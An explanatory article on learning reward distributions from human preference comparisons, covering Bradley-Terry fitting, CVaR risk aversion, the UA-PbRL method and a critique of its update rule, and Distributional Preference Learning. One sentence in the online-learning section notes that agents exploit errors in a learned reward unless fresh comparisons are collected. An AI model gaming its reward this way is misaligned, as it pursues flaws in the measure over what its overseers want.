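# Learning distributional reward models for risk-averse reinforcement learning from human preferences

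## How can an agent learn rewards from comparisons, and what does it mean for it to avoid risk?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) methods train an agent from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores every step the agent takes, which is hard to write for a task like scrambling an egg. But people can watch two attempts and pick the better one. Most PbRL methods use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each behaviour a single number, and then train the agent to maximise the average of that number. When the behaviour is text from a language model, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

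A smaller group of methods fits a probability distribution over the reward and trains the agent to guard against the low end of that distribution. One is Uncertainty-Aware PbRL (UA-PbRL), which Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*.

### Two routes across a yard

For example, a delivery robot might have to cross a yard. A short route goes over loose ground, where a wheel may sink, and a longer one follows a paved path around the edge. At each moment the robot is in some *state* (such as its position and speed) and takes an *action* (such as moving forward or turning left). Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and a *segment* is a continuous part of a trajectory. One policy can produce many different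 trajectories, because the loose ground may hold sometimes and give way at other times.

If every step carries a reward $r$, the *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones counting a little less:

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

Suppose the robot has a 0.1 probability of getting stuck on the short route. The return is −50 if it gets stuck and 10 otherwise, so the mean return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The long route takes more time but always returns 3. An agent that maximises the mean therefore takes the short route, despite the risk of getting stuck.

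### From choices to rewards

The robot's designers may have no such numbers, only people's opinions of its trips. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how to learn from opinions alone in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the policy and the reward. Earlier researchers had learned from rankings, mostly on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's experience, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

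Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the summed rewards of segments $A$ and $B$. Then the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 in reward raises an option's chance of being preferred to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Chess ratings similarly convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, traces the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and says Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

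Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. This is maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_w-R_l)}},$$

where each pair $(w, l)$ lists the winner of a comparison and then the loser. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every segment's reward changes nothing. Researchers have to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the rewards average out at zero.

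Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, doubt that people judge clips by summed reward. They favour a model in which people judge by regret, meaning how much expected return a decision gave up compared with the best decision available. The two models make different predictions when outcomes depend on luck. Under the summed-reward model, a judge who sees a lucky short crossing and a long one compares 10 with 3 and picks the short route with probability 0.999. If the robot got stuck on the short route, the judge practically never picks it. Under the regret model, the judge compares the average returns, 4 for the short route and 3 for the long one, and picks the short route with probability 0.73 even when the clip shows the robot stuck. Knox and colleagues find that wrongly assuming summed reward often does little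 harm to the trained agent, provided its designers avoid one particular pitfall. Neither model accounts for a judge who dislikes the risk of the short route.

### Why an unbeaten item heads for infinity

Maximum likelihood can produce extreme rewards when comparisons are few. Suppose $A$ is compared with $B$ once and wins. The loss from this comparison is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is $A$'s lead in reward. The loss is 0.31 at $d=1$, 0.0067 at $d=5$, and 0.00005 at $d=10$. It keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. If another item $C$ wins ninety of a hundred comparisons with $B$, its best-fitting lead over $B$ is only $\log(90/10) \approx 2.2$. The fitted rewards therefore place $A$ infinitely far above $C$, even though $A$ has won only one comparison.

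*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example where this misleads the agent. Three options have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. That single comparison favors the third option with probability 0.27. If it does, the fit puts the third option's reward infinitely far above the first's, and an agent that trusts the fit chooses the third option, whose true reward is 0.

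*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) states that, in general, a finite and unique best fit exists only if the graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A trajectory that appears in only one comparison breaks this condition because it cannot have both won and lost.

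Newman traces the problem to maximum likelihood's implicit assumption that every score is equally plausible beforehand, however large, which puts nearly all the weight on huge values. Newman instead uses a prior, a starting belief about the scores, that has the same effect as giving every item one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent. If $B$ is that average opponent, with its reward held at zero, the item with a single win now gets $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ and the item with ninety wins in a hundred gets about 2.1, so the second item ranks higher, as it should. Xu and colleagues build on this method but learn the prior from the data.

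In practice, neural networks rarely reach infinite rewards, because they share parameters across trajectories and training stops at some point. Christiano and colleagues also penalised large weights and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption limits the damage from one mistaken answer, though raising the reward of an unbeaten segment still always improves the fit. Fitted rewards can also be too close together. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) fitted Bradley-Terry rewards for two tasks with a simulated walking robot and found that the predictions bunched in the middle of the range and missed much of the true structure. With few labels, a fitted reward can be badly wrong without any sign of this in the number itself, and the infinite reward is best seen as the extreme case of this problem.

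### Averaging over the worst outcomes

An agent that should avoid getting stuck needs a goal other than the mean. The usual choice is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a technique for optimising it over portfolios of investments. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, define it for reinforcement learning as

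$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q_u(R)\,du,$$

where the quantile $q_u(R)$ is the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least $u$. For a handful of possible outcomes the recipe is simple, and *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) derives it from the same integral: sort the outcomes from worst to best, take them in order until their probabilities add up to $\alpha$, and average what has gone in.

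In the worst tenth of outcomes on the short route, the robot always gets stuck, so the CVaR at 0.1 is −50. The worst fifth is half failures and half successes, so the CVaR at 0.2 is (0.1 × −50 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.2 = −20. At $\alpha = 1$, every outcome counts and CVaR equals the mean.

| Level α | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | short |
| 0.5 | −2 | 3 | long |
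| 0.2 | −20 | 3 | long |
| 0.1 | −50 | 3 | long |

The switch comes at $\alpha = 6/7$, or about 0.86. A policy that takes the long route is *risk-averse* in the sense used here because it gives up some average return, in this case one point per trip, to improve its worst outcomes.

The common textbook description of CVaR, as the average of all returns at or below the $\alpha$-quantile, works only for continuous distributions. On the short route at $\alpha = 0.2$, that quantile is 10 and every outcome lies at or below it, so this description gives 4 instead of the correct −20. The quantile itself is called the *value-at-risk*, and it does not measure how bad the failures are. If getting stuck gave a return of −500 instead of −50, the value-at-risk at 0.2 would stay at 10, while the CVaR would fall from −20 to −245.

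CVaR also makes the reward model's errors on bad outcomes matter more. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, point out that CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad trajectory by as much as $1/\alpha$. Suppose the reward model scores getting stuck at −20 when the true reward is −50. The mean of the short route is then off by 3, and its CVaR at 0.1 is off by 30. Rare failures tend to appear in few comparisons, so a risk-averse agent relies most on the rewards that were learned from the least data.

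### Three sources of uncertainty

A reward or a return can be uncertain for several reasons, and a model with one number per behaviour runs them together. Take a reward model whose only input is which route the robot chose, and three sets of comparisons between the routes:

- Five comparisons, of which the short route won three.
- A thousand comparisons from a divided public, in which 600 people always prefer the short route and 400 always prefer the long one.
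- A thousand comparisons from people who agree completely, on ground so bad that it gives way in 40% of crossings. They choose the short route whenever the robot got through.

The short route wins 60% of the comparisons in each set, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives it the same reward advantage in each, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

The first set has too few comparisons. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called *epistemic*, and more comparisons would reduce it. Xu and colleagues target this kind of uncertainty.

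In the second set, the cause is *disagreement between judges*, so a thousand more answers would not change the split. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this disagreement as one case of *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Another case is the criterion a person had in mind.

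The third set reflects *chance in the environment*. More crossings would make the estimate of the failure rate more precise but would not lower the rate itself. Researchers call randomness that further data cannot remove *aleatoric*, whether it comes from the ground or the judges.

A scalar reward model does not represent any of the three sources of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty-aware reward models for language models, describes the standard assumption that each item has one fixed true reward and all the randomness lies in people's answers. Under that assumption, only the model's estimate of the reward is uncertain. Some researchers assume instead that the reward itself varies at random around a mean. Data on a single pair of items cannot show which assumption is right, because a small fixed gap in reward and a large gap blurred by noise can both produce a 60–40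 split in answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures two of the sources, using the spread among several value networks for the lack of data and the spread among several people's ratings for disagreement.

One source of uncertainty can also add to another, and UA-PbRL relies on this. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a short risky route and a longer reliable one, like the two across the yard. Noise on the risky route makes its trajectories more varied, so people compare each one less often and its reward stays more uncertain. Scarce comparisons therefore serve as a sign of danger, but only an indirect one, since a wide, safe field that the robot can cross in many ways would also yield varied trajectories with few comparisons each.

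### Offline and online learning

An agent's options for dealing with scarce comparisons depend on when it gets its data. In *online* learning, the agent keeps acting while people keep judging its behavior. Christiano and colleagues simultaneously ran the policy to produce new trajectories, had people compare segments from them, and trained the reward model on the answers. Fresh comparisons stopped the agent from exploiting errors in the learned reward. The researchers also trained several reward models on resampled data and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although this selection made results worse on some tasks.

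In *offline* learning, the data are fixed. In the standard version that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent has a set of trajectories without rewards and human comparisons between some of their segments, and it cannot interact with the environment any further. Typically, a reward model learns from the comparisons and assigns a reward to every step in the dataset, and an offline algorithm then trains the policy on the result. This approach suits robots that are costly or dangerous to run, and UA-PbRL uses it. However, if a trajectory won its only comparison, no one can collect more comparisons to check that result.

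A distributional reward model replaces the single reward estimate for each state and action with a probability distribution. A high estimate based on one lucky comparison can then have a different distribution from an equally high estimate based on hundreds. Using these distributions, an agent can apply a risk measure such as CVaR to its returns and avoid states where the reward might be very low.

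## How can scarce comparisons be turned into a distribution over rewards?

UA-PbRL starts from each trajectory's record of wins and losses. Some earlier methods instead train an ensemble of reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Xu and colleagues object that the link between this disagreement and the uncertainty in people's preferences remains largely unexplained. They try to make the link explicit by giving each trajectory its own prior belief. As people compare a trajectory more often, this belief should grow firmer and the trajectory's reward distribution should become narrower.

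The method trains two neural networks. One supplies the prior, and the other outputs a distribution over the reward at each step. An update rule combines the prior with the recorded choices to produce training targets for the reward network. The rule has a solid proof, but the published equations give much weaker grounds for trusting the width of the final distributions.

### Reward as the odds of beating an average trajectory

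Xu and colleagues fix the zero point by requiring the rewards of all trajectories to add up to zero. A trajectory with reward 0 is then average, and a trajectory with reward $r$ beats it with probability

$$\phi = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad r = \log\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

The reward is the logarithm of the odds of beating an average trajectory. A reward of 0 means an even chance, a reward of log 4 ≈ 1.39 means 80%, and a reward of −1.39 means 20%. Newman interprets tournament players' scores the same way.

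A sensible prior is easier to state for $\phi$ than for the reward itself. Unlike a uniform prior on rewards, a uniform prior on $\phi$ does not favour huge rewards, because $\phi$ is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. (Xu and colleagues write that a uniform prior on rewards puts "a vanishing fraction of its weight" on huge values, which reverses Newman's point, but their method does not depend on this claim.) The uniform prior on $\phi$ corresponds to a bell-shaped prior on rewards, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.81, which puts only about 1% of its weight beyond ±5.

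### A prior that works like extra comparisons

The method looks for the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) rewards, which are the most probable ones once the prior and the data are both taken into account. For the prior on $\phi$, Xu and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over probabilities. It has two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its density is proportional to $\phi^{\alpha-1}(1-\phi)^{\beta-1}$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the level $\alpha$ of CVaR.)

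Changing variables from $\phi$ to $r$ multiplies the density by $\phi(1-\phi)$, which leaves $\phi^{\alpha}(1-\phi)^{\beta}$. Apart from a constant, the quantity to maximise is therefore

$$\sum_{(w,l)} \log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}} \;+\; \sum_{\tau}\Big[\alpha_\tau \log \phi_\tau + \beta_\tau \log(1-\phi_\tau)\Big].$$

The left-hand sum is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to the recorded choices, where $w$ is the winner of a comparison and $l$ the loser. The right-hand sum acts like $\alpha_\tau$ extra wins and $\beta_\tau$ extra losses for each trajectory $\tau$ against an opponent with reward 0. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives Newman's remedy for infinite rewards, which adds one win and one loss per trajectory.

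The extra comparisons also fix the zero point, and Newman notes that they make a separate convention unnecessary. The fitted rewards then generally no longer sum to exactly zero, but the average of $\phi$ is exactly one half when $\alpha=\beta=1$ for every trajectory.

### Learning the prior from the data

Xu and colleagues give each trajectory a Beta distribution, adding one to its $\alpha$ when it wins a comparison and one to its $\beta$ when it loses. A trajectory that appears in many comparisons gets a sharply peaked distribution. Simple counting works in a small grid world, where the agent moves between a few dozen cells, because the same short segments recur often. The counts are very uneven. In one grid world with 5,000 comparisons between eight-step segments, a tenth of the segments appear in three comparisons or fewer, while the most common one appears in 1,277.

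Counting doesn't work for robots with continuous positions and speeds, because hardly any two segments are identical. Instead, a neural network maps each segment to its $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and similar segments should get similar values. Training favours parameters that explain the recorded wins and losses, and penalises departures from a neutral starting belief, Beta(1, 1). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the usual log-likelihood is used to fit the data, the best parameters for a trajectory with $W$ wins and $L$ losses are $1+W$ and $1+L$, the same as from counting.

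However, the paper's printed formula differs from the usual log-likelihood: a loss contributes $-\log\phi$ when it should contribute $\log(1-\phi)$. With the printed term, a win and a loss cancel out, so a trajectory with 19 wins and 19 losses keeps the neutral Beta(1, 1), as if it had never been compared. For a trajectory with more losses than wins, the objective has no maximum. This may only be a misprint, and the experiments may have used the correct term.

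The strength of the penalty also affects how much each vote counts. Xu and colleagues list a "regularizer weight" of 0.1 for this network. If that number multiplies the penalty, and the data terms are summed over comparisons, the best parameters become $1+10W$ and $1+10L$, so every vote would count ten times.

A more basic problem is that UA-PbRL uses the same comparisons twice, first to set the prior and then in the fit. A prior should express what is known before seeing the data. Statisticians do sometimes estimate a prior from data, but usually many items share that prior, so each has little influence on it. In UA-PbRL, each trajectory's own results shape its own prior.

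Counting votes also ignores the strength of the opponent. Suppose a trajectory beats an opponent with a fixed reward of −2 three times. With the neutral prior, the MAP reward is 0.47, because beating a weak opponent is little evidence of a high reward. With the counted prior, $\alpha$ rises to 4 and the MAP reward rises to 1.50, because the three wins count as if they had come against an average opponent.

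The learned prior affects how the trained agent behaves. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with Beta(1, 1) for every trajectory in a test with a simulated four-legged robot, the robot's average time in the risky region rose from 21.8 to 44.4 steps per episode. That comparison cannot separate the benefit of knowing which trajectories are well tested from the effect of using the data twice.

### The update rule

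No formula gives the MAP rewards directly when trajectories have many opponents, so UA-PbRL approaches them in steps. Write $s = e^{r}$ for the strength of a trajectory, $s_j$ for the strength of opponent $j$, and $w_j$ and $l_j$ for the number of wins and losses against that opponent. Setting the derivative of the MAP objective to zero and rearranging gives the update

$$s' = \frac{\dfrac{\alpha}{s+1} + \displaystyle\sum_j \frac{w_j\, s_j}{s+s_j}}{\dfrac{\beta}{s+1} + \displaystyle\sum_j \frac{l_j}{s+s_j}}, \qquad r' = \log s'.$$

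The numerator adds up the wins, with more weight on wins over strong opponents. The denominator adds up the losses, with more weight on losses to weak opponents. The terms with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent the extra comparisons against an opponent of strength 1.

For example, suppose people have compared a trajectory only with a single opponent whose reward stays at 0. Then $s_j=1$, every term has the same denominator $s+1$, and the update reduces to

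$$r' = \log\frac{\alpha+W}{\beta+L}.$$

The result doesn't depend on the starting value, so one step reaches the final answer. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, three wins and no losses give log 4 ≈ 1.39, an 80% chance of beating an average trajectory, whereas maximum likelihood would give infinity. Using the same three wins to set the prior makes $\alpha=4$ and raises the answer to log 7 ≈ 1.95, or 87.5%, as if the trajectory had won six times.

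Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that repeated updates converge to the maximum of the MAP objective from any starting point, whenever a maximum exists. Newman had proved this for $\alpha=\beta=1$, and the extension to other values is short because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only change the number of extra comparisons. The proof updates one trajectory's strength at a time and holds the others constant. A standard inequality for logarithms shows that each update raises the objective unless the strength is already at a fixed point. The objective is bounded above and has only one maximum, so the strengths converge to it.

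It matters that the proof updates one trajectory at a time. Suppose $A$ has beaten $B$ three times and lost once, and there is no prior. The rule sets $A$'s strength to three times $B$'s, and $B$'s strength to a third of $A$'s. If both start at 1 and change together, they become 3 and 1/3, then return to 1 and 1, and repeat this cycle forever. If $A$ changes first and $B$ responds to the new value, they reach the correct ratio of 3 in one round. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* proves that, for fits without a prior, sequential updates always converge once they are close to the solution, while simultaneous ones can fail to.

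In this example, a prior that adds one win and one loss for each trajectory damps the oscillation. With simultaneous updates, $A$'s strength then goes through 1, 2, 1.27 and 1.71 as it converges to 1.52. The published UA-PbRL algorithm goes through the trajectories in turn, but it does not specify whether each update uses the opponents' rewards from before the pass or those already updated during it.

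### The network that outputs a distribution

The updates produce one reward for each whole segment, whereas an agent needs rewards for individual steps, including steps in segments that no one has judged. The reward model is a causal transformer, a network that reads a sequence and bases its output at each step only on that step and the earlier ones. For step $t$ it outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the reward is a random draw from the corresponding normal distribution:

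$$\hat r_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,1).$$

Writing the draw as a mean plus scaled noise lets training adjust both $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$. The network also uses dropout, which adds further variation by randomly switching off some of its units.

Training repeats the same steps for every trajectory. The network draws a reward for each step, and their discounted sum is the starting value $\hat r^0$. The update rule then runs $K$ times and turns $\hat r^0$ into a target $\hat r^K$. Finally, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error

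$$\big(\hat r^K - \hat r^0\big)^2.$$

This loss depends only on the segment's total reward. If a segment contains a good step and a bad step, its target doesn't show which is which, so the network has to infer this from other segments that contain one step without the other. Uncertainty also accumulates over steps. With independent noise and no discounting, a hundred steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 each give the segment's total a standard deviation of 1.

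### How wide the distribution should be

In the example with a single opponent at reward 0, exact answers are available. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the posterior for $\phi$ is Beta($\alpha+W$, $\beta+L$), and the reward has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \psi'(\alpha+W)+\psi'(\beta+L), \qquad \psi'(n) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k^2},$$

where the formula for $\psi'$, the trigamma function, holds for whole numbers $n$. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, this gives the following values.

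| Record | MAP reward | Standard deviation of the reward | Probability of being worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 1 loss | 0 | 1.14 | 50% |
| 19 wins, 19 losses | 0 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 3 wins, 0 losses | 1.39 | 1.39 | 6% |
| 19 wins, 4 losses | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.08% |

The last two trajectories have the same MAP reward, but the one with only three comparisons is about eighty times as likely to be worse than average. Using the data twice would make the exact posterior too narrow. For 19 wins and 19 losses, its standard deviation would fall from 0.32 to 0.23.

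By the same formula, the posterior is wide only when comparisons are scarce. Disagreement and chance determine where it is centered. In the yard example, the short route won 60% of the comparisons in each of three sets. If the long route's reward is fixed at 0, the set with five comparisons gives the short route's reward a standard deviation of 0.82. Each set with a thousand comparisons gives 0.065, whether the split came from disagreement among people or from treacherous ground.

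*Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the work, describes the same ingredients as the 2025 paper, including the MAP objective, the informative prior and the generative reward model, but traces the uncertainty to "the diverse backgrounds of individuals". The 2025 paper attributes it to rarely compared trajectories instead. *Uncertainty-aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, which applies preference learning to policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise, again points to people's different backgrounds. The mathematics of the Beta posterior supports the 2025 account, because a thousand people who split 600 to 400 leave almost no uncertainty in the posterior even though they disagree.

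### Why training tends to narrow it

The reward network learns from targets produced by the update rule, not from the exact posterior. By Theorem 4.1, these targets approach the same peak from every starting point, so they differ less the more often the rule runs. In the single-opponent example, they are identical after one step. The target is always 0 for a trajectory with one win and one loss, and also for a trajectory with 19 of each, so the targets don't reflect the difference in posterior spread (1.14 versus 0.32).

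The effect on the learned spread follows from the published equations. (The released code may depart from them, for instance in how it passes gradients through the update.) Near the peak $m$, the $K$ updates together act like a linear rule with some slope $b$:

$$\hat r^K = m + b\,(\hat r^0 - m).$$

If the network's draws have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\hat r^0=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$ and the target is

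$$\hat r^K = m + b(\mu-m) + b\sigma\,\varepsilon.$$

For a slope between 0 and 1, the network can match this target exactly by setting its mean to $m+b(\mu-m)$ and its standard deviation to $b\sigma$. Each round of fitting therefore multiplies the standard deviation by $b$. With $b=0.5$, an initial standard deviation of 1 falls to about 0.001 after ten rounds. With a negative slope, the best non-negative standard deviation is zero in the first round.

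This calculation treats the target as a fixed number during each round. If gradients also pass through the update, the average loss is $(1-b)^2\left[(\mu-m)^2+\sigma^2\right]$, which is smallest when $\mu=m$ and $\sigma=0$, so the spread vanishes in this case too.

The argument requires a slope of less than 1 in absolute value. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* gives the slope of a single update when the other strengths stay fixed. This slope always lies between −1 and 1, and it is zero when the results match the model's expected win rates. The prior's extra comparisons can enter the formula as ordinary data, and the slope of $K$ updates is the single-update slope raised to the power $K$.

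The spread would still shrink from round to round if the opponents' rewards were also random draws. If the rule runs until the trajectory's own reward settles, the settled value varies with the opponents' rewards, but by less than they do, because the prior keeps pulling it towards a fixed value.

Xu and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they acknowledge that a fixed number of updates may not reach the exact peak. They argue that the remaining variation is useful because the different targets represent distinct points within the posterior. Larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the prior more weight, which should reduce the variation for well-tested trajectories. The reward network could then learn a smaller $\sigma$ for them.

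However, the variation left after a few updates does not reliably shrink as evidence increases. For a trajectory with one win and one loss against an opponent fixed at reward 2, one update with $\alpha=\beta=1$ leaves 21% of a small initial error. With ten wins and ten losses, it leaves only 5%, as the explanation requires. But with the counted prior, which is meant to carry the information about confidence, the update leaves 18% and 21% respectively, so the trajectory with ten times as much evidence keeps slightly more of its initial variation.

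Some errors can last much longer when all the rewards are updated at once. In Newman's tests with 1,000 simulated players and 50,000 games, the fit without a prior took about 12 rounds to reach high precision, and the fit with one took about 185. This is probably because only the extra comparisons added by the prior can correct an error shared by all the rewards. If every trajectory has $n$ balanced comparisons and the neutral prior, a simultaneous round leaves about $n/(n+2)$ of a small shared error. After ten rounds, 82% remains for $n=100$ and 0.6% for $n=3$. This leftover variation grows with the number of comparisons, while the true uncertainty falls.

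The paper's list of settings includes learning rates and layer sizes but not the dropout rate, the number of reward samples per trajectory or the value of $K$. All three affect how much spread remains. The theorem guarantees accurate targets when $K$ is large, but a large $K$ also removes the variation from which the network is supposed to learn $\sigma$. A small $K$ preserves some of that variation, but the targets may be inaccurate.

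The squared error also cannot learn a spread from disagreement between targets. Suppose the network cannot tell apart two segments with targets of −1 and 1. If the noise is independent of the targets, the average loss at $\mu=0$ is $1+\sigma^2$, which is still lowest at $\sigma=0$. A likelihood loss for a normal distribution includes the term $(\hat r^K-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)+\log\sigma$ and would be lowest at $\sigma=1$ here. But changing the loss alone would not fix the single-opponent example, since its targets do not vary.

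Drawing the targets from the posterior would fix the problem in that example. Estimating the posterior's spread from how sharply the objective curves at its peak would take less computation. For one win and one loss, this estimate gives a standard deviation of 1.0, compared with the exact value of 1.14. For 19 wins and 19 losses, it gives 0.32, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

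The trained networks do keep some spread, and in the grid worlds it is larger in the risky regions. This may be because the spread starts wide everywhere and shrinks fastest at the steps the network sees most often during training. Safe trajectories resemble one another, so their steps get more training than the scattered steps of risky ones. The spread would then track how common a step is in the data rather than how many comparisons support its reward, and the gap between regions would fade as both spreads approached zero. A longer training run could test this, as could a dataset in which people compare the varied trajectories often and the repetitive ones rarely. If $\sigma$ reflects scarce comparisons, it should be larger for the repetitive trajectories in that dataset.

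## What else can a reward distribution stand for, and how is it learned?

In UA-PbRL, a wide reward distribution for a behaviour should mean that people have rarely compared it with others. Other methods output distributions that look the same, but their width means something different. In Distributional Preference Learning (DPL), the width reflects disagreement between judges or criteria, which remains however many comparisons people make. Bayesian reward learning produces a distribution over reward functions, and its width reflects how many different functions still fit the evidence. An agent that guards against the low end of the distribution therefore behaves differently in each case.

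### Ordinary reward models rank options by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an option $a$ as $u(a,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context, such as who is judging or by which criterion. A judge picks the option with the higher value. The reward model's input includes $a$ but not $z$, so the data show only how often $a$ beats $b$ across all contexts:

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

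where a tie counts as half a win. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks the options by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average chance of beating the options in the set $\mathcal A$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A} p(a,b).$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each option any reward. It holds because the best fit predicts the right total number of wins for every option. Predicted wins rise with reward by the same formula for all options, so an option with more actual wins must get a higher reward. (A small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a finite solution, leaves the order unchanged.)

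The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant rather than omitting it is worth −1 to 80% of students and +10 to the 20% who need it. Mentioning it is then worth 1.2 on average, but students prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot leaves it out.

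Borda count can also rank options differently from their average values even when the majority in every pairwise comparison agrees with the averages. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three options. Option A has a value of 10 for 60% of judges and 0 for the rest. B has a value of 3 for 90% of judges, including all those who like A, and 1 for the others. C has a value of 2 for everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. But the Borda counts are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the reward model puts B first. If C were missing from the data, A would come first, so the order of two options can depend on which other options people compared.

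Hidden context does less harm when it adds the same kind of independent noise to every option. Under mild conditions, the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average value. In general, though, how strongly a judge feels about an option counts only through how high it stands in that judge's own ranking. This gives the low-income students too little weight, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme views. Voters can also gain under Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and judges who want to steer a reward model have the same incentive.

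No algorithm can recover the average values from choices alone. Suppose one option is worth 0 to every judge, and the other is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. The judges would split 50–50. If the second option were instead worth 1 to half the judges and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1, but the judges would still split 50–50.

### Learning a spread from conflicting answers

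DPL leaves the comparisons as they are and gives each option a distribution of values. In the mean-and-variance version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss for a comparison that $a$ won against $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version instead spreads probability over evenly spaced values $u_1 < \dots < u_n$. Its loss is

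$$-\log\Big[\sum_{i>j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \tfrac12\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)\Big],$$

where $p_i(a)$ is the probability that $a$ has the value $u_i$. With two peaks it can represent two opposed camps, which a normal distribution cannot.

The model can learn a separate spread for each option because a wide distribution pulls win rates towards 50%. For example, against opponents with fixed values of −1 and 1, an option with mean 0 and $\sigma=0.43$ wins 99% and 1% of the time, respectively. With $\sigma=2$, these rates become 69% and 31%. Conflicting answers therefore keep $\sigma$ above zero, whereas the squared error in UA-PbRL tends to shrink it.

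DPL's distributions do not show when data are scarce, and Siththaranjan and colleagues state that they do not try to model uncertainty from limited data. If an option has won its only comparison, DPL gives it an extreme value, as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would, and also shrinks its spread. UA-PbRL should give the same option a wide distribution.

To measure how much hidden context affects a dataset, they adapt a statistic from regression:

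$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb E[\sigma^2]}.$$

$r^2$ is the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between options, and the rest comes from hidden context. Multiplying every $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same constant changes neither $r^2$ nor the mean-and-variance loss, so $r^2$ doesn't depend on an arbitrary unit of value.

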